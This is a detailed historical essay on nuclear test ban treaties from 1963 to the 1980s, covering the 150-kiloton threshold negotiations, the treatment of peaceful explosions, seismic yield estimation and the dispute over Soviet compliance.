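Underground testing still released some radioactive debris. UNSCEAR cites a report that 32 underground tests at the Nevada site contaminated land outside its boundaries through venting, the escape of radioactive material. In December 1970, the Baneberry test opened a fissure in the Nevada desert and sent a radioactive cloud about three kilometres into the air. The United States then stopped testing there for several months while it revised its procedures. Operators also released some gas on purpose, for example to clear a tunnel so people could enter.

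None of this necessarily broke the treaty, which forbids an underground explosion only if its debris leaves the country. Cratering explosions came closest to violating it because they were meant to throw earth into the air. In January 1965 a Soviet cratering explosion at Semipalatinsk dug a lake basin and released debris detectable over Japan. The United States asked for an explanation, and Moscow played down the leak. American cratering tests raised the same problem. In 1985 the Reagan administration told Congress that Soviet venting had violated the treaty, but neither side ever withdrew over the issue.

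The treaty does not define how much debris counts as a breach. Improved instruments could detect amounts too small to hurt anyone, and a strict reading would have put both governments in violation. They protested occasionally and kept testing. Even so, IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, notes that underground tests, though more numerous, exposed people to less radiation than atmospheric tests did.

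### France and China

France and China refused to sign the treaty. France had first tested in the Algerian desert, with four explosions at the surface in 1960 and 1961 and then 13 underground. In 1966 it moved to the Pacific atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa and resumed atmospheric testing, with 41 tests by 1974. It hung most of the devices from balloons, 220 to 500 metres up, to reduce local fallout. The wind usually carried the debris east over empty ocean, but after the test of 17 July 1974 rain brought some of it down on Tahiti, 1,200 kilometres away.

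China exploded its first device in October 1964 and had carried out 22 atmospheric tests at Lop Nor, in its western desert, by 1980. The largest, in November 1976, had a yield of 4 megatons.

These 63 tests released about 31 megatons, 7 percent of the total for all atmospheric tests, but they kept fallout from disappearing. Strontium-90 deposition in the northern hemisphere stayed between about 5 and 8 petabecquerels a year from 1967 to 1971. From 1968 most of it came from Chinese tests, while French tests contributed most in the southern hemisphere.

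France and China both eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere without joining the treaty. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its tests in 1973. France did not accept the court's authority and tested again that year and the next. In 1974, however, it announced that it would move its tests underground. Protest from its neighbours probably mattered more than the treaty. The treaty may have helped indirectly, since it is easier to condemn atmospheric testing when the largest nuclear powers have given it up. China began underground tests in 1969 but continued atmospheric ones until 1980, so this pressure evidently affected it less.

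### The Vela event

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. Vela satellites had recorded the same signal from many French and Chinese tests. If this was another test, its yield was a few kilotons. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel, acting separately or together. Both were parties to the treaty, and both have denied responsibility.

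The White House asked a panel of scientists, chaired by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the evidence. The satellite's two light sensors did not agree with each other as they had in earlier tests. Aircraft searched for debris but found nothing conclusive. In 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion and suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight. Many intelligence officials and government scientists disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory pointed to underwater sound from the right area at about the right time. In 2018 the physicists Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright added an analysis of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep and argued that an explosion was the best explanation.

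The case for a test now looks stronger than the panel judged it to be, but no government has officially confirmed one. Atmospheric tests are relatively easy to detect, but this episode shows that a detected signal can still leave doubt about whether a test took place. Even proof of an explosion would not have shown who was responsible. The National Academy of Sciences observes that a state could make this hard to establish by setting off a device on a ship or an aircraft. With no treaty organisation to investigate, each government drew its own conclusion. Washington also had reason not to press the matter, since a finding against Israel would have been diplomatically awkward.

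Two years earlier, in 1977, the Soviet Union had told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing an underground test in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence had missed the activity, and international action then stopped it.

### Would testing have moved underground anyway?

The American record gives some reason to think so. The United States resumed testing in September 1961 and held all ten of that year's tests underground. Even in 1962, when it ran a large atmospheric series in the Pacific, more than half of its 96 tests were underground. Fallout had made atmospheric tests unpopular at home and among allies, and designers could develop the smaller warheads they now wanted without them. On this view, the treaty put into law a change that the United States had already begun.

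The treaty seems to have changed where the Soviet Union tested. The country carried out 138 tests in 1961 and 1962, only two of them underground. Nothing it did before the treaty suggests that it was about to give up atmospheric testing, yet it stopped completely after the treaty.

France is also hard to square with the view that the move underground was inevitable. It already knew how to test underground and was free to choose, yet it returned to the atmosphere in 1966, just as it was developing a thermonuclear weapon, and tested there for eight more years. Atmospheric tests required no drilling or containment and placed fewer limits on yield.

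Rivalry gave both superpowers another reason to resume atmospheric testing. The United States conducted its 1962 series largely in response to the Soviet tests of the previous autumn. Without a treaty, if one side had decided to explode a large weapon in the air or study its effects in space, the other would have been under pressure to follow. The Joint Chiefs clearly thought this could happen again, since they insisted that the United States stay ready for it.

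Without the treaty, American testing would probably still have moved mostly underground, with occasional atmospheric series, and Soviet testing would probably have moved later or less completely. The treaty's main achievement was to end both countries' atmospheric testing permanently, which the moratorium had failed to do. There is little sign that it reduced the amount of testing or slowed the development of new warheads. It also removed the fallout that had made so many people care about testing, which may have weakened the pressure for a complete ban.

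## How the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons was chosen and what it changed

The second limit took far less time to negotiate than the first. In June 1974 Soviet and American delegations in Moscow drafted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in about three weeks, leaving the number of kilotons blank. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, settled the number at their summit, which began on 27 June. Timerbaev (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation, describes the talks in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*.

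Both leaders wanted an agreement to sign at the summit. They had hoped for a new one on strategic missiles, but neither government could settle its own position in time. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, conclude that the leaders turned to a threshold ban to show that the summit had succeeded. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Both men favoured a complete test ban, so their account needs checking against the governments' own records.

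The records support the view that the treaty's purpose was modest. In March 1974 Jan Lodal of the National Security Council staff advised Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, to take no initiative on testing. If Kissinger wanted one for political reasons, Lodal recommended a threshold ban as the least troublesome choice, calling it "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance" (*Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*).

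### What outside monitors could have policed

Lodal's memorandum also shows that the threshold could have been lower. American monitors could detect and identify all but about 2 percent of seismic events as strong as an ordinary 5-kiloton test, which left about four doubtful events a year. A state could in theory muffle a test of up to 50 kilotons by conducting it in a cavity or soft soil. Allowing for that, Lodal thought the United States could verify a threshold of seismic magnitude 4.5 with high confidence, which is equivalent to 5 to 50 kilotons depending on the ground. The 150-kiloton limit that Nixon and Brezhnev chose was at least three times as high.

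A threshold also requires measuring each test's yield, and the United States was much better at detecting tests than at estimating their yields. The government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Because this error is proportional to the yield, the range for a 75-kiloton test would be about 38 to 150 kilotons, so doubling the limit from 75 to 150 kilotons did not make yields easier to judge. Van der Vink and Paine report that American officials considered thresholds of 75, 100 and 150 kilotons, and that seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor all three.

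### Who wanted which number

According to van der Vink and Paine, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could respond, Kissinger raised the figure because he had learned overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was most likely chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage in large tests, since large explosions in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas and tests on Amchitka Island raised political and environmental objections, while the Soviet Union could presumably go on using Novaya Zemlya.

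The American documents complicate this story. *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (Kissinger, 1974) set out Nixon's instructions before the summit, which required a threshold of at least 100 kilotons. On 20 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Kissinger told the council that the figure was 150 for the time being. Schlesinger said the difference between 75 and 150 kilotons was "not very great" for the United States and that a lower threshold might even help it. So 150 was already under discussion a week before the summit, and Schlesinger was not yet insisting on it. He may have changed his mind later or passed on other people's objections.

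Timerbaev heard a third version in 1984 from William Hyland, a former deputy of Kissinger's. According to Hyland, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, which Kissinger thought far too high. He and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on 200. Kissinger then decided that 200 was still a bit high and had Nixon propose 150. Brezhnev withdrew with two colleagues to discuss it, then returned and accepted. Gromyko kept arguing for 200 until the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told him to sit down and listen. Timerbaev was not in the room but thought the story fairly reliable. The American record of the summit, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, confirms that the United States proposed 150 kilotons and Brezhnev accepted, calling it "a big concession on our part".

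Weapons officials on both sides wanted room for large tests. Timerbaev recalls that the Soviet nuclear and defence ministries asked for a sliding scale that allowed one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. The Soviet delegates saw that this would require stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and that a treaty permitting megaton tests would be hard to defend in public. In Washington, the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission asked, in *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), for terms that would let the United States modernise its forces and certify its deployed weapons. They suggested a threshold of seismic magnitude 5.8 and an annual quota of five tests.

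The accounts differ about who asked for what, but all describe a bargain over weapons programmes and how the limit would look to the public. None links the 150-kiloton figure to the smallest explosion that either side could detect or measure.

Verification did influence the form of the limit. The Soviet Union had proposed two thresholds, with tests below about 5 to 10 kilotons unrestricted and a quota on tests between that level and a higher one. Kissinger objected that other countries could not check the quota because a state could set off several devices at once. He also argued against a very high limit, telling the council that an uncertainty factor of 1.5 to 2 would make a threshold of 500 kilotons "essentially meaningless".

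### The terms

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 3 July 1974. It forbids underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, starting on 31 March 1976. Each party must also limit the number of its tests "to a minimum" and continue negotiating towards a complete ban. Brezhnev had suggested the "minimum" clause in place of a quota, but the treaty does not define the term. He also wanted to set a deadline of four or five years for a complete ban, but the Americans refused to accept any deadline.

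Like the 1963 treaty, the 1974 treaty relies on national technical means rather than inspectors, but it also requires the parties to share information. Its protocol, reproduced in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), confines all weapon tests to designated sites. Each party must describe the boundaries and geology of its sites, including the density of the rock and the depth of the water table, and report the coordinates of each test afterwards.

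A party must also disclose the yield, time, depth and location of two tests for each geologically distinct area. The yields of these tests should be as close as possible to 150 kilotons and no lower than 15. The other side could use these figures and the signals it had already recorded to work out the bias correction for each area.

With this information, the 1974 treaty could set its limit in kilotons, whereas Eisenhower's 1960 offer had limited seismic magnitude. A muffled 200-kiloton test therefore violates the 1974 treaty even if its seismic signal is faint.

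The parties agreed to share most of the data only when they exchanged ratification documents, and the treaty did not enter into force until 11 December 1990, according to FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1974). Van der Vink and Paine date the data exchange to June 1988, more than 12 years after the limit took effect. In the meantime, the United States estimated Soviet yields without the calibration data the negotiators had thought necessary, and accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

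The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Van der Vink and Paine call this the "whoops" clause, although it is not in the treaty's articles or its protocol. Kissinger told the National Security Council that the idea came from the Soviets, and Nixon authorized the delegation to accept up to two such breaches a year.

Some allowance was necessary because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. American policy in 1976 was to test devices with design yields up to the full 150 kilotons, according to the Office of the Historian. If actual yields scatter evenly around the design value, about half the devices designed for exactly 150 kilotons would exceed the limit. The policy also called for measures to make this less likely, and Washington told its negotiator, Walter Stoessel, to confirm the understanding with Moscow. Iklé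 (1976), writing as director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reported that officials were still working out tighter criteria.

### Tests before the deadline

The treaty left 21 months between signature and the start of the limit. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the delay to the need to negotiate a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. According to the American documents, another reason was to allow time for large tests. Even before the summit, Nixon had ordered the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission to plan how to complete "all essential testing" above 100 kilotons by 1 January 1976. The two agencies preferred a start on 1 July 1976, and Schlesinger said they could finish three warheads by then. The start date in the treaty falls halfway between those two dates.

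At the council meeting, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled that the Soviet Union had hurried to finish its tests before the 1963 treaty took effect and asked whether it was doing so again. The director of central intelligence saw no sign of it. Nixon said the United States could also speed up its tests, and Schlesinger replied that it planned to, emphasizing yields above the threshold.

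The United States used the interval to test prototypes of new missile warheads and bombs at yields of roughly 300 to 1,050 kilotons, or two to seven times the coming limit. In 1987 testimony that van der Vink and Paine quote, the director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory told Congress that these tests had provided enough data to certify the yields of the B83 bomb and of warheads for two new missiles, the MX and the Trident II. All three weapons entered service in the 1980s or later, years after the limit took effect.

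The director added that his laboratory normally assumed the Soviet Union had done similar tests. The Soviet Union did set off several large explosions on Novaya Zemlya in the second half of both 1974 and 1975, though it is less clear which weapons they were meant to test.

Each side therefore already had data from high-yield tests for its next generation of weapons when it began to observe the limit. That data also made small violations seem less important, since the other side would learn less from an illegal test. A cap on training runs announced long in advance would similarly give developers a reason to rush large runs before it took effect.

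### Closing the loophole for peaceful explosions

Article III of the treaty exempts explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. On its own, this exemption would have made the limit easy to evade, because a device for moving earth uses the same technology as a weapon. A country that fired a 500-kiloton excavation charge would learn something about building a 500-kiloton warhead. India had just shown how broadly a country could apply the word "peaceful". In May 1974 its foreign secretary told the American embassy that India had carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion, according to the Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*.

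The exemption mattered much more to Moscow than to Washington. Timerbaev counts 27 American peaceful explosions, the last in 1973, and says the programme's director told him the economic returns were disappointing. The Soviet Union carried out 124 between 1965 and 1988. Its engineers used or planned to use them to create underground gas stores, put out burning wells and dig canals.

At the summit, Brezhnev offered to invite American observers to peaceful nuclear explosions. Kissinger warned Gromyko that the United States could not ratify the treaty without some assurance about these explosions, according to another Office of the Historian *Memorandum of Conversation*. Gromyko refused to make one agreement wait for the other, so the leaders signed the weapons treaty and left peaceful explosions to separate talks.

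By September the American agencies had largely agreed to oppose any peaceful explosion above 150 kilotons. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, 1974) also reported considerable opposition in Congress to the threshold treaty, largely because members saw the exemption for peaceful explosions as a serious loophole. Moscow asked for three larger explosions a year. According to a later *Memorandum of Conversation* (Office of the Historian), Kissinger replied that this would make verification impossible.

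The talks on peaceful explosions opened on 7 October 1974 and took 18 months, compared with about three weeks for the weapons treaty. Brezhnev and Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty on 28 May 1976. It limits each individual explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit as for a weapon test. A group of explosions set off no more than five seconds apart may total up to 1,500 kilotons.

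The negotiators classified explosions by location so that they would not have to judce what each one was for. Any explosion at a designated weapon site counts as a weapon test, and one anywhere else counts as peaceful. An agreed statement, which the State Department's *Treaty Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1976) summarises, adds that developing a new explosive device is not a peaceful application and that a country must do it at its weapon sites.

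Group explosions required closer checks because distant seismometers register only the combined signal. Ten charges of 150 kilotons could look much like one of 1,400 kilotons with a few small ones beside it. The treaty therefore allows a group to exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side can identify and measure each explosion in it. Observers may lower an instrument into each device's hole and record how fast the shock wave travels outward, which indicates the yield. They may not see the device or any information about its design. For explosions totalling between 100 and 150 kilotons, observers may attend if both sides agree.

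The Soviet Union had never before accepted such on-site observation under an arms control agreement. In 1963 it had refused to allow more than three inspections a year under a complete test ban. It now accepted foreign observers so that it could keep its programme of peaceful explosions, which it valued. The 150-kiloton limit restricted that programme little, since Timerbaev puts the largest Soviet peaceful explosions at 80 to 140 kilotons and the largest American one at 105.

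### Fourteen years under the limit

The Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990, but both governments said they were observing the limits. In 1976 the United States sent the Soviet Union a note saying so and asked for the same assurance in return, according to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. International law also obliged both countries not to defeat the treaties' purpose in the meantime, because they had signed the treaties and had not announced that they would not ratify them.

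Van der Vink and Paine count about 220 American and about 278 Soviet nuclear explosions between the date the limit took effect and ratification, or roughly 15 and 19 a year. The Soviet rate was about the same as in 1964–74. The American rate was less than half its earlier average, but the treaty can hardly explain the drop, because American testing had already fallen to 20 to 30 a year in the early 1970s.

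Few tests had exceeded the limit before the treaty. For 1969 to 1973, Timerbaev cites a media figure of seven American tests above 150 kilotons and an official figure of 18 Soviet ones. On these numbers, the treaty restricted Soviet testing more than American testing, but did not affect most tests in either country.

High yields were also becoming less useful. As a rule, an explosion must be eight times as powerful to produce the same blast pressure twice as far away. A missile that lands half as far from a hardened target, such as a missile silo, can therefore do the same damage with an eighth of the yield. If engineers halved the miss distance, a 150-kiloton warhead could replace one of 1,200 kilotons. Lodal had pointed out in March 1974 that accuracy mattered more than yield in most weapons of interest, and that American strategic research was already concentrating on missiles and guidance.

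Designers also learned to extrapolate from smaller tests. They could explode a version of a device at reduced yield, compare the measurements with their calculations, and then calculate how the full version would perform. This was less certain than a full-yield test, but they could compare their results with those of the large tests before 1976. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that better accuracy and extrapolation reduced the treaty's already marginal value as arms control.

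### Too high, or too costly for the United States

Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the National Security Council in June 1974 that the benefits of a threshold disappeared as the number rose. He warned that people would see a high threshold as "no limit at all". Many supporters of arms control made the same complaint about 150 kilotons. President Carter later set the treaty aside to seek a complete ban because he thought the threshold did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

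Other critics thought the limit would hurt the United States. Schlesinger told the same meeting that, on purely military grounds, a threshold ban favoured the Soviet Union. Soviet missiles could carry heavier payloads, and a ban would stop the United States from developing high-yield warheads, where the Soviets had concentrated their work, while leaving the Soviets free to catch up at low yields, where the Americans led. Kissinger thought the ban favoured the United States, which could get more yield from a warhead of a given weight. He expected the treaty to slow Soviet efforts to turn heavy payloads into greater explosive power.

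Nixon told the council he had never thought a test ban was "any damn good". He supported the 1974 treaty because he expected Congress to restrain American weapons programmes anyway, while the Soviet Union faced no such domestic restraint. After the summit, he told the public that the treaty "extends significantly" the limits begun in 1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

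*A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a polemical policy paper, argued against ratifying the treaty. It said that the limit preserved a Soviet lead in high-yield warheads and kept the United States from developing better weapons against hardened targets. It reported that, on a dozen occasions by 1978, correcting a fault in American weapons had required a nuclear test, and argued that the treaty would prevent any repair that required a test above 150 kilotons. It also objected that the MX and Trident II missiles had to use older warhead designs because only those had passed full-yield tests before the limit.

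The Livermore director described the same practice as a success in his testimony, since the earlier tests had allowed his laboratory to certify the new warheads. Both accounts suggest that the limit restricted high-yield design. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* quotes two other Livermore officials who blamed the treaty for an apparent plateau in warhead technology and denied that designers had run out of ideas. They had an interest in freer testing, but their complaint is plausible for large warheads. But Schlesinger had told Nixon in 1974 that the country could stop testing altogether without severe damage, because accuracy and the design of re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, now mattered more.

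## The dispute over whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit

For most of the 1980s, the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Nobody disputed that the tests had taken place, only how large they were. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from Columbia University, calls detecting and identifying explosions of this size "easy", but yield estimation "remarkably contentious". Much of the dispute was over a correction of a few tenths of a unit on the magnitude scale.

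### How seismologists estimate a yield

The first waves to reach a distant station are P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock much as sound does the air. An analyst measures the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, and how long one cycle of the wave lasts at that point, usually 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. These two measurements give the magnitude:

magnitude = log (swing ÷ length of one cycle) + distance correction

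The swing is measured in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The logarithm is to base 10, so a swing ten times as large adds one unit. The distance correction accounts for the waves weakening as they travel. The rock under a station can also strengthen or weaken the signal, so analysts adjust for each station and average the results from many.

They then convert the magnitude into a yield:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

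M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants that seismologists fit to explosions of known yield. The United States kept its values of A and B secret, but van der Vink and Paine report that it derived them from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Both sites lie above unusually hot rock, which weakens P waves more than the colder rock under the Soviet sites does, so the formula overestimates Soviet yields without the bias correction.

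American scientists had seen this happen with their own Longshot test, an 80-kiloton explosion set off in 1965 on an Alaskan island with cold rock beneath it. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to its magnitude, they got 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the true yield. The same error would have made a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test look like one of about 560 kilotons.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the correction produces a large error in the estimated yield. Suppose B is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, and the true bias for Kazakhstan is 0.35, the figure the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Dan Davis used. A 150-kiloton Soviet test would then appear to be about 410 kilotons with no correction and about 250 with half the correction.

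Without access to the Soviet sites, American seismologists had to estimate the bias indirectly. One method used surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that, among explosions with equally strong surface waves, the Soviet ones had P-wave magnitudes 0.3 to 0.4 higher than those in Nevada. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also suggested hot rock under the western United States. The evidence for a sizeable bias was therefore strong, though its exact value was still debatable.

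### Why a factor of two is not a licence to cheat

Under the official factor-of-two uncertainty, 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half would fall between 118 and 190. A 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 kilotons or less only about once in 40 attempts, and at 600 or more equally often. The chance that two such tests would both be estimated at 150 or less is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000.

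However, a cheating state could also get away with a reading above 150 kilotons, as long as measurement error could have produced the same reading from a legal test. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would read below 300 almost nine times in ten, so that test alone would rarely prove a violation.

A series of illegal tests is harder to disguise than a single one, because random errors tend to cancel out. The average reading for ten 200-kiloton tests would probably lie between about 160 and 250 kilotons, still above the 150-kiloton limit. *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a 1988 talk by a supporter of a complete ban, estimates that designers needed five to ten tests to develop a new weapon, although not all of them would have to exceed the limit.

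The testing country would also be unsure how well the other side could measure its tests. Under Carter, a working group of the Special Coordination Committee, a White House committee on national security, considered this uncertainty in the case of a complete ban. It expected that the consequences of getting caught, and uncertainty about what the United States could detect, would restrain Soviet leaders from cheating unless they had an urgent reason.

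Systematic error, which affects every test in the same way, is more dangerous than random error. If American analysts had consistently underestimated Soviet yields, and Moscow had known it, Soviet designers could have exceeded the limit by that margin for years, and averaging more tests would not have exposed them. The official factor-of-two uncertainty included some allowance for systematic error because the United States had never calibrated the Soviet sites. But a bias correction that is too small makes Soviet yields look too high, which can lead to a false accusation but cannot hide a violation.

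Analysts can reduce random error by combining different kinds of waves. Besides P waves and surface waves, they can use Lg waves, which travel through the upper part of the Earth's crust. If the errors are independent, the combined factor of uncertainty is

F = e^(ln K ÷ √Z)

where K is the factor for each method and Z is the number of methods. If each method has a factor of two, combining two of them gives about 1.6 and combining three gives about 1.5. Seismologists tried this on Nevada tests, where the separate methods had factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13. A weighted average of the three, which gave the most accurate method the most influence, had a factor of 1.33.

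The combined method does not remove a systematic error in the bias correction, and for tests below about 50 kilotons the surface and Lg waves may be too weak to reach stations outside the Soviet Union. For large tests, though, the United States could have estimated yields with an uncertainty smaller than a factor of two. According to van der Vink and Paine, policymakers kept hearing the old figure because the government had not formally adopted the combined method.

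### From half a correction to "likely violation"

After the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the American monitoring network, began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration, which took office in January 1977, complained privately to Moscow. The Soviet government strongly rejected the charge.

In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a bias correction. It recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure it did not underestimate Soviet yields. The smaller correction reduced the risk of missing a violation but made false alarms more likely. In the example above, a legal 150-kiloton test would still look like an illegal 250-kiloton test after half the correction.

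*A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* gives a more political account, saying that the Carter White House ordered the new method to avoid confronting Moscow. The method roughly halved the estimates. The paper quotes Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who said that some Soviet tests had appeared to reach 400 kilotons under the original criteria. The example gives about the same figure for a legal test with no correction. Longshot had shown the need for a correction 12 years earlier, so the change had a scientific basis whatever the White House's motives. An administration determined to clear the Soviet Union would also have had little reason to stop at halving the estimates.

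The paper also compares Soviet tests with one another, which avoids the problem of bias. Most of the suspicious explosions were at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, so the bias should have been similar for all of them. The paper says tests there after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those between 1976 and 1978. If the earlier tests were close to the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones were close to 300 kilotons. For the later ones to be legal, the Soviet Union must have kept its earlier tests below 75 kilotons for almost three years, which the paper argues is implausible.

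The Office of Technology Assessment replied that this argument depends on a guess about Soviet behaviour. Testing in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. Soviet designers had carried out several large tests just before the deadline, so they may have had less need to test near the limit straight afterwards. The increase in yields was a good reason to look more closely, but it did not show whether the yields exceeded 150 kilotons.

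By 1982 the accusations were public. In July of that year Eugene Rostow, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, expressed "real concerns" about the number of Soviet tests. President Reagan said in March 1983 that there was every reason to believe in "numerous violations". His January 1984 report to Congress was more cautious, acknowledging ambiguities in the evidence but concluding that some tests were likely violations. Later reports repeated the charge. The Soviet Union complained too. A file list at the Ronald Reagan Library includes a draft reply to a Soviet protest about an American test of 2 April 1985.

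In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment reached the opposite conclusion. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. All the Soviet estimates fell within the range expected from measurement error if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons.

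The office also published calculations by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986.

| Date | Yield from P waves alone (kilotons) | Yield from P waves and surface waves (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 | 149 |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 | not available |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 | 161 |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 | not available |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 | not available |
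| 27 October 1984 | 140 | not available |

The P-wave estimates average 153 kilotons. The true average was probably a little lower, because the largest estimates tend to be ones that erred upward. The result depends on the bias correction of 0.35, which Sykes and colleagues chose so that the P waves would agree with the surface waves. With a much smaller correction, all six tests would appear to break the limit.

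Van der Vink directed the office's study, so his later article with Paine does not independently confirm it. Statistical studies by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory provide better support. They found that Soviet testing was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit, and Milo Nordyke, who led the laboratory's treaty verification programme, told the Senate so in February 1987. Livermore had no obvious reason to defend the treaty, since some of its officials blamed the limit for holding back their work.

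The administration did not change its position immediately. In June 1988 William Burns, then director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that a violation had likely occurred. When a committee asked for his reasoning, he said the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But that uncertainty was not evidence that the Soviet Union had cheated.

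The evidence available by 1988 made systematic cheating unlikely. It could not rule out an occasional test slightly above 150 kilotons, but the two governments had already agreed to tolerate one or two small, unintended breaches a year.

### The case for measuring on site

The administration had better grounds for wanting more accurate measurements than for accusing the Soviet Union of cheating. The U.S. Department of State's *Interagency Report On The Limitations Of Verifying Nuclear tests* (1986) warned that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300 or as small as 75. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on testing, repeated this to the Senate early in 1987. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that such statements made the extremes sound likely.

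Barker also argued that violations mattered more than they had in 1974. Most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, much smaller than those of the early 1970s, so a secret test at 300 to 450 kilotons could no longer be "dismissed as having little military significance". This argument is reasonable because such a test would come close to the full yield of a 500-kiloton warhead, while designers of a multi-megaton weapon would learn much less from it.

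Ratifying the treaty as it stood would not have removed the doubt, because neither side could check the test yields the other would disclose. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* warned that Moscow could supply false figures to make all its tests look smaller. The Office of Technology Assessment also noted that many experts questioned the value of data nobody could validate.

The administration proposed to measure Soviet tests on site with a method called CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. Van der Vink and Paine put the distance between the holes at about 10 metres, while *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science, gives about 50 feet, or 15 metres. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it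 at the point the wave has reached. Equipment on the surface repeatedly measures the length of intact cable, which shows how fast the shock wave is spreading.

A more powerful explosion produces a faster shock wave. For a brief period, its radius in many kinds of rock roughly follows a formula from the Los Alamos laboratory:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t ÷ W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the radius in metres, W the yield in kilotons and t the time in milliseconds. After two milliseconds, the formula gives a radius of about 21.0 metres for a 150-kiloton explosion and 22.1 metres for a 200-kiloton one. Surveyors have to measure the distance between the cable and the device very precisely, because a one-metre error changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

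The analyst also has to choose which part of the recording to use, and the right choice depends on the rock. Van der Vink and Paine give the example of Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite. One time interval gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while a narrower one gave 60. The shape of the container and the position of the device inside it can also cause errors.

In August 1986 the administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at the Soviet sites. It based this prediction on four experiments in Nevada, and the prediction applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock where the United States had already tested. The table compares this accuracy with that of the other methods, using estimates from the Office of Technology Assessment.

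| Method | Factor of uncertainty | Range for 95 percent of estimates of a 150-kiloton test (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| Official estimate of seismic accuracy | 2 | 75–300 |
| Combined seismic methods, Soviet site not calibrated | 1.5 to 1.6 | about 95–240 |
| Combined seismic methods, Soviet site calibrated | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| CORRTEX, as claimed | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| Chemical analysis of radioactive debris from the test | 1.1 | 136–165 |

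Debris analysis is the most accurate method, but it requires access to the site and may reveal secrets about the weapon's design.

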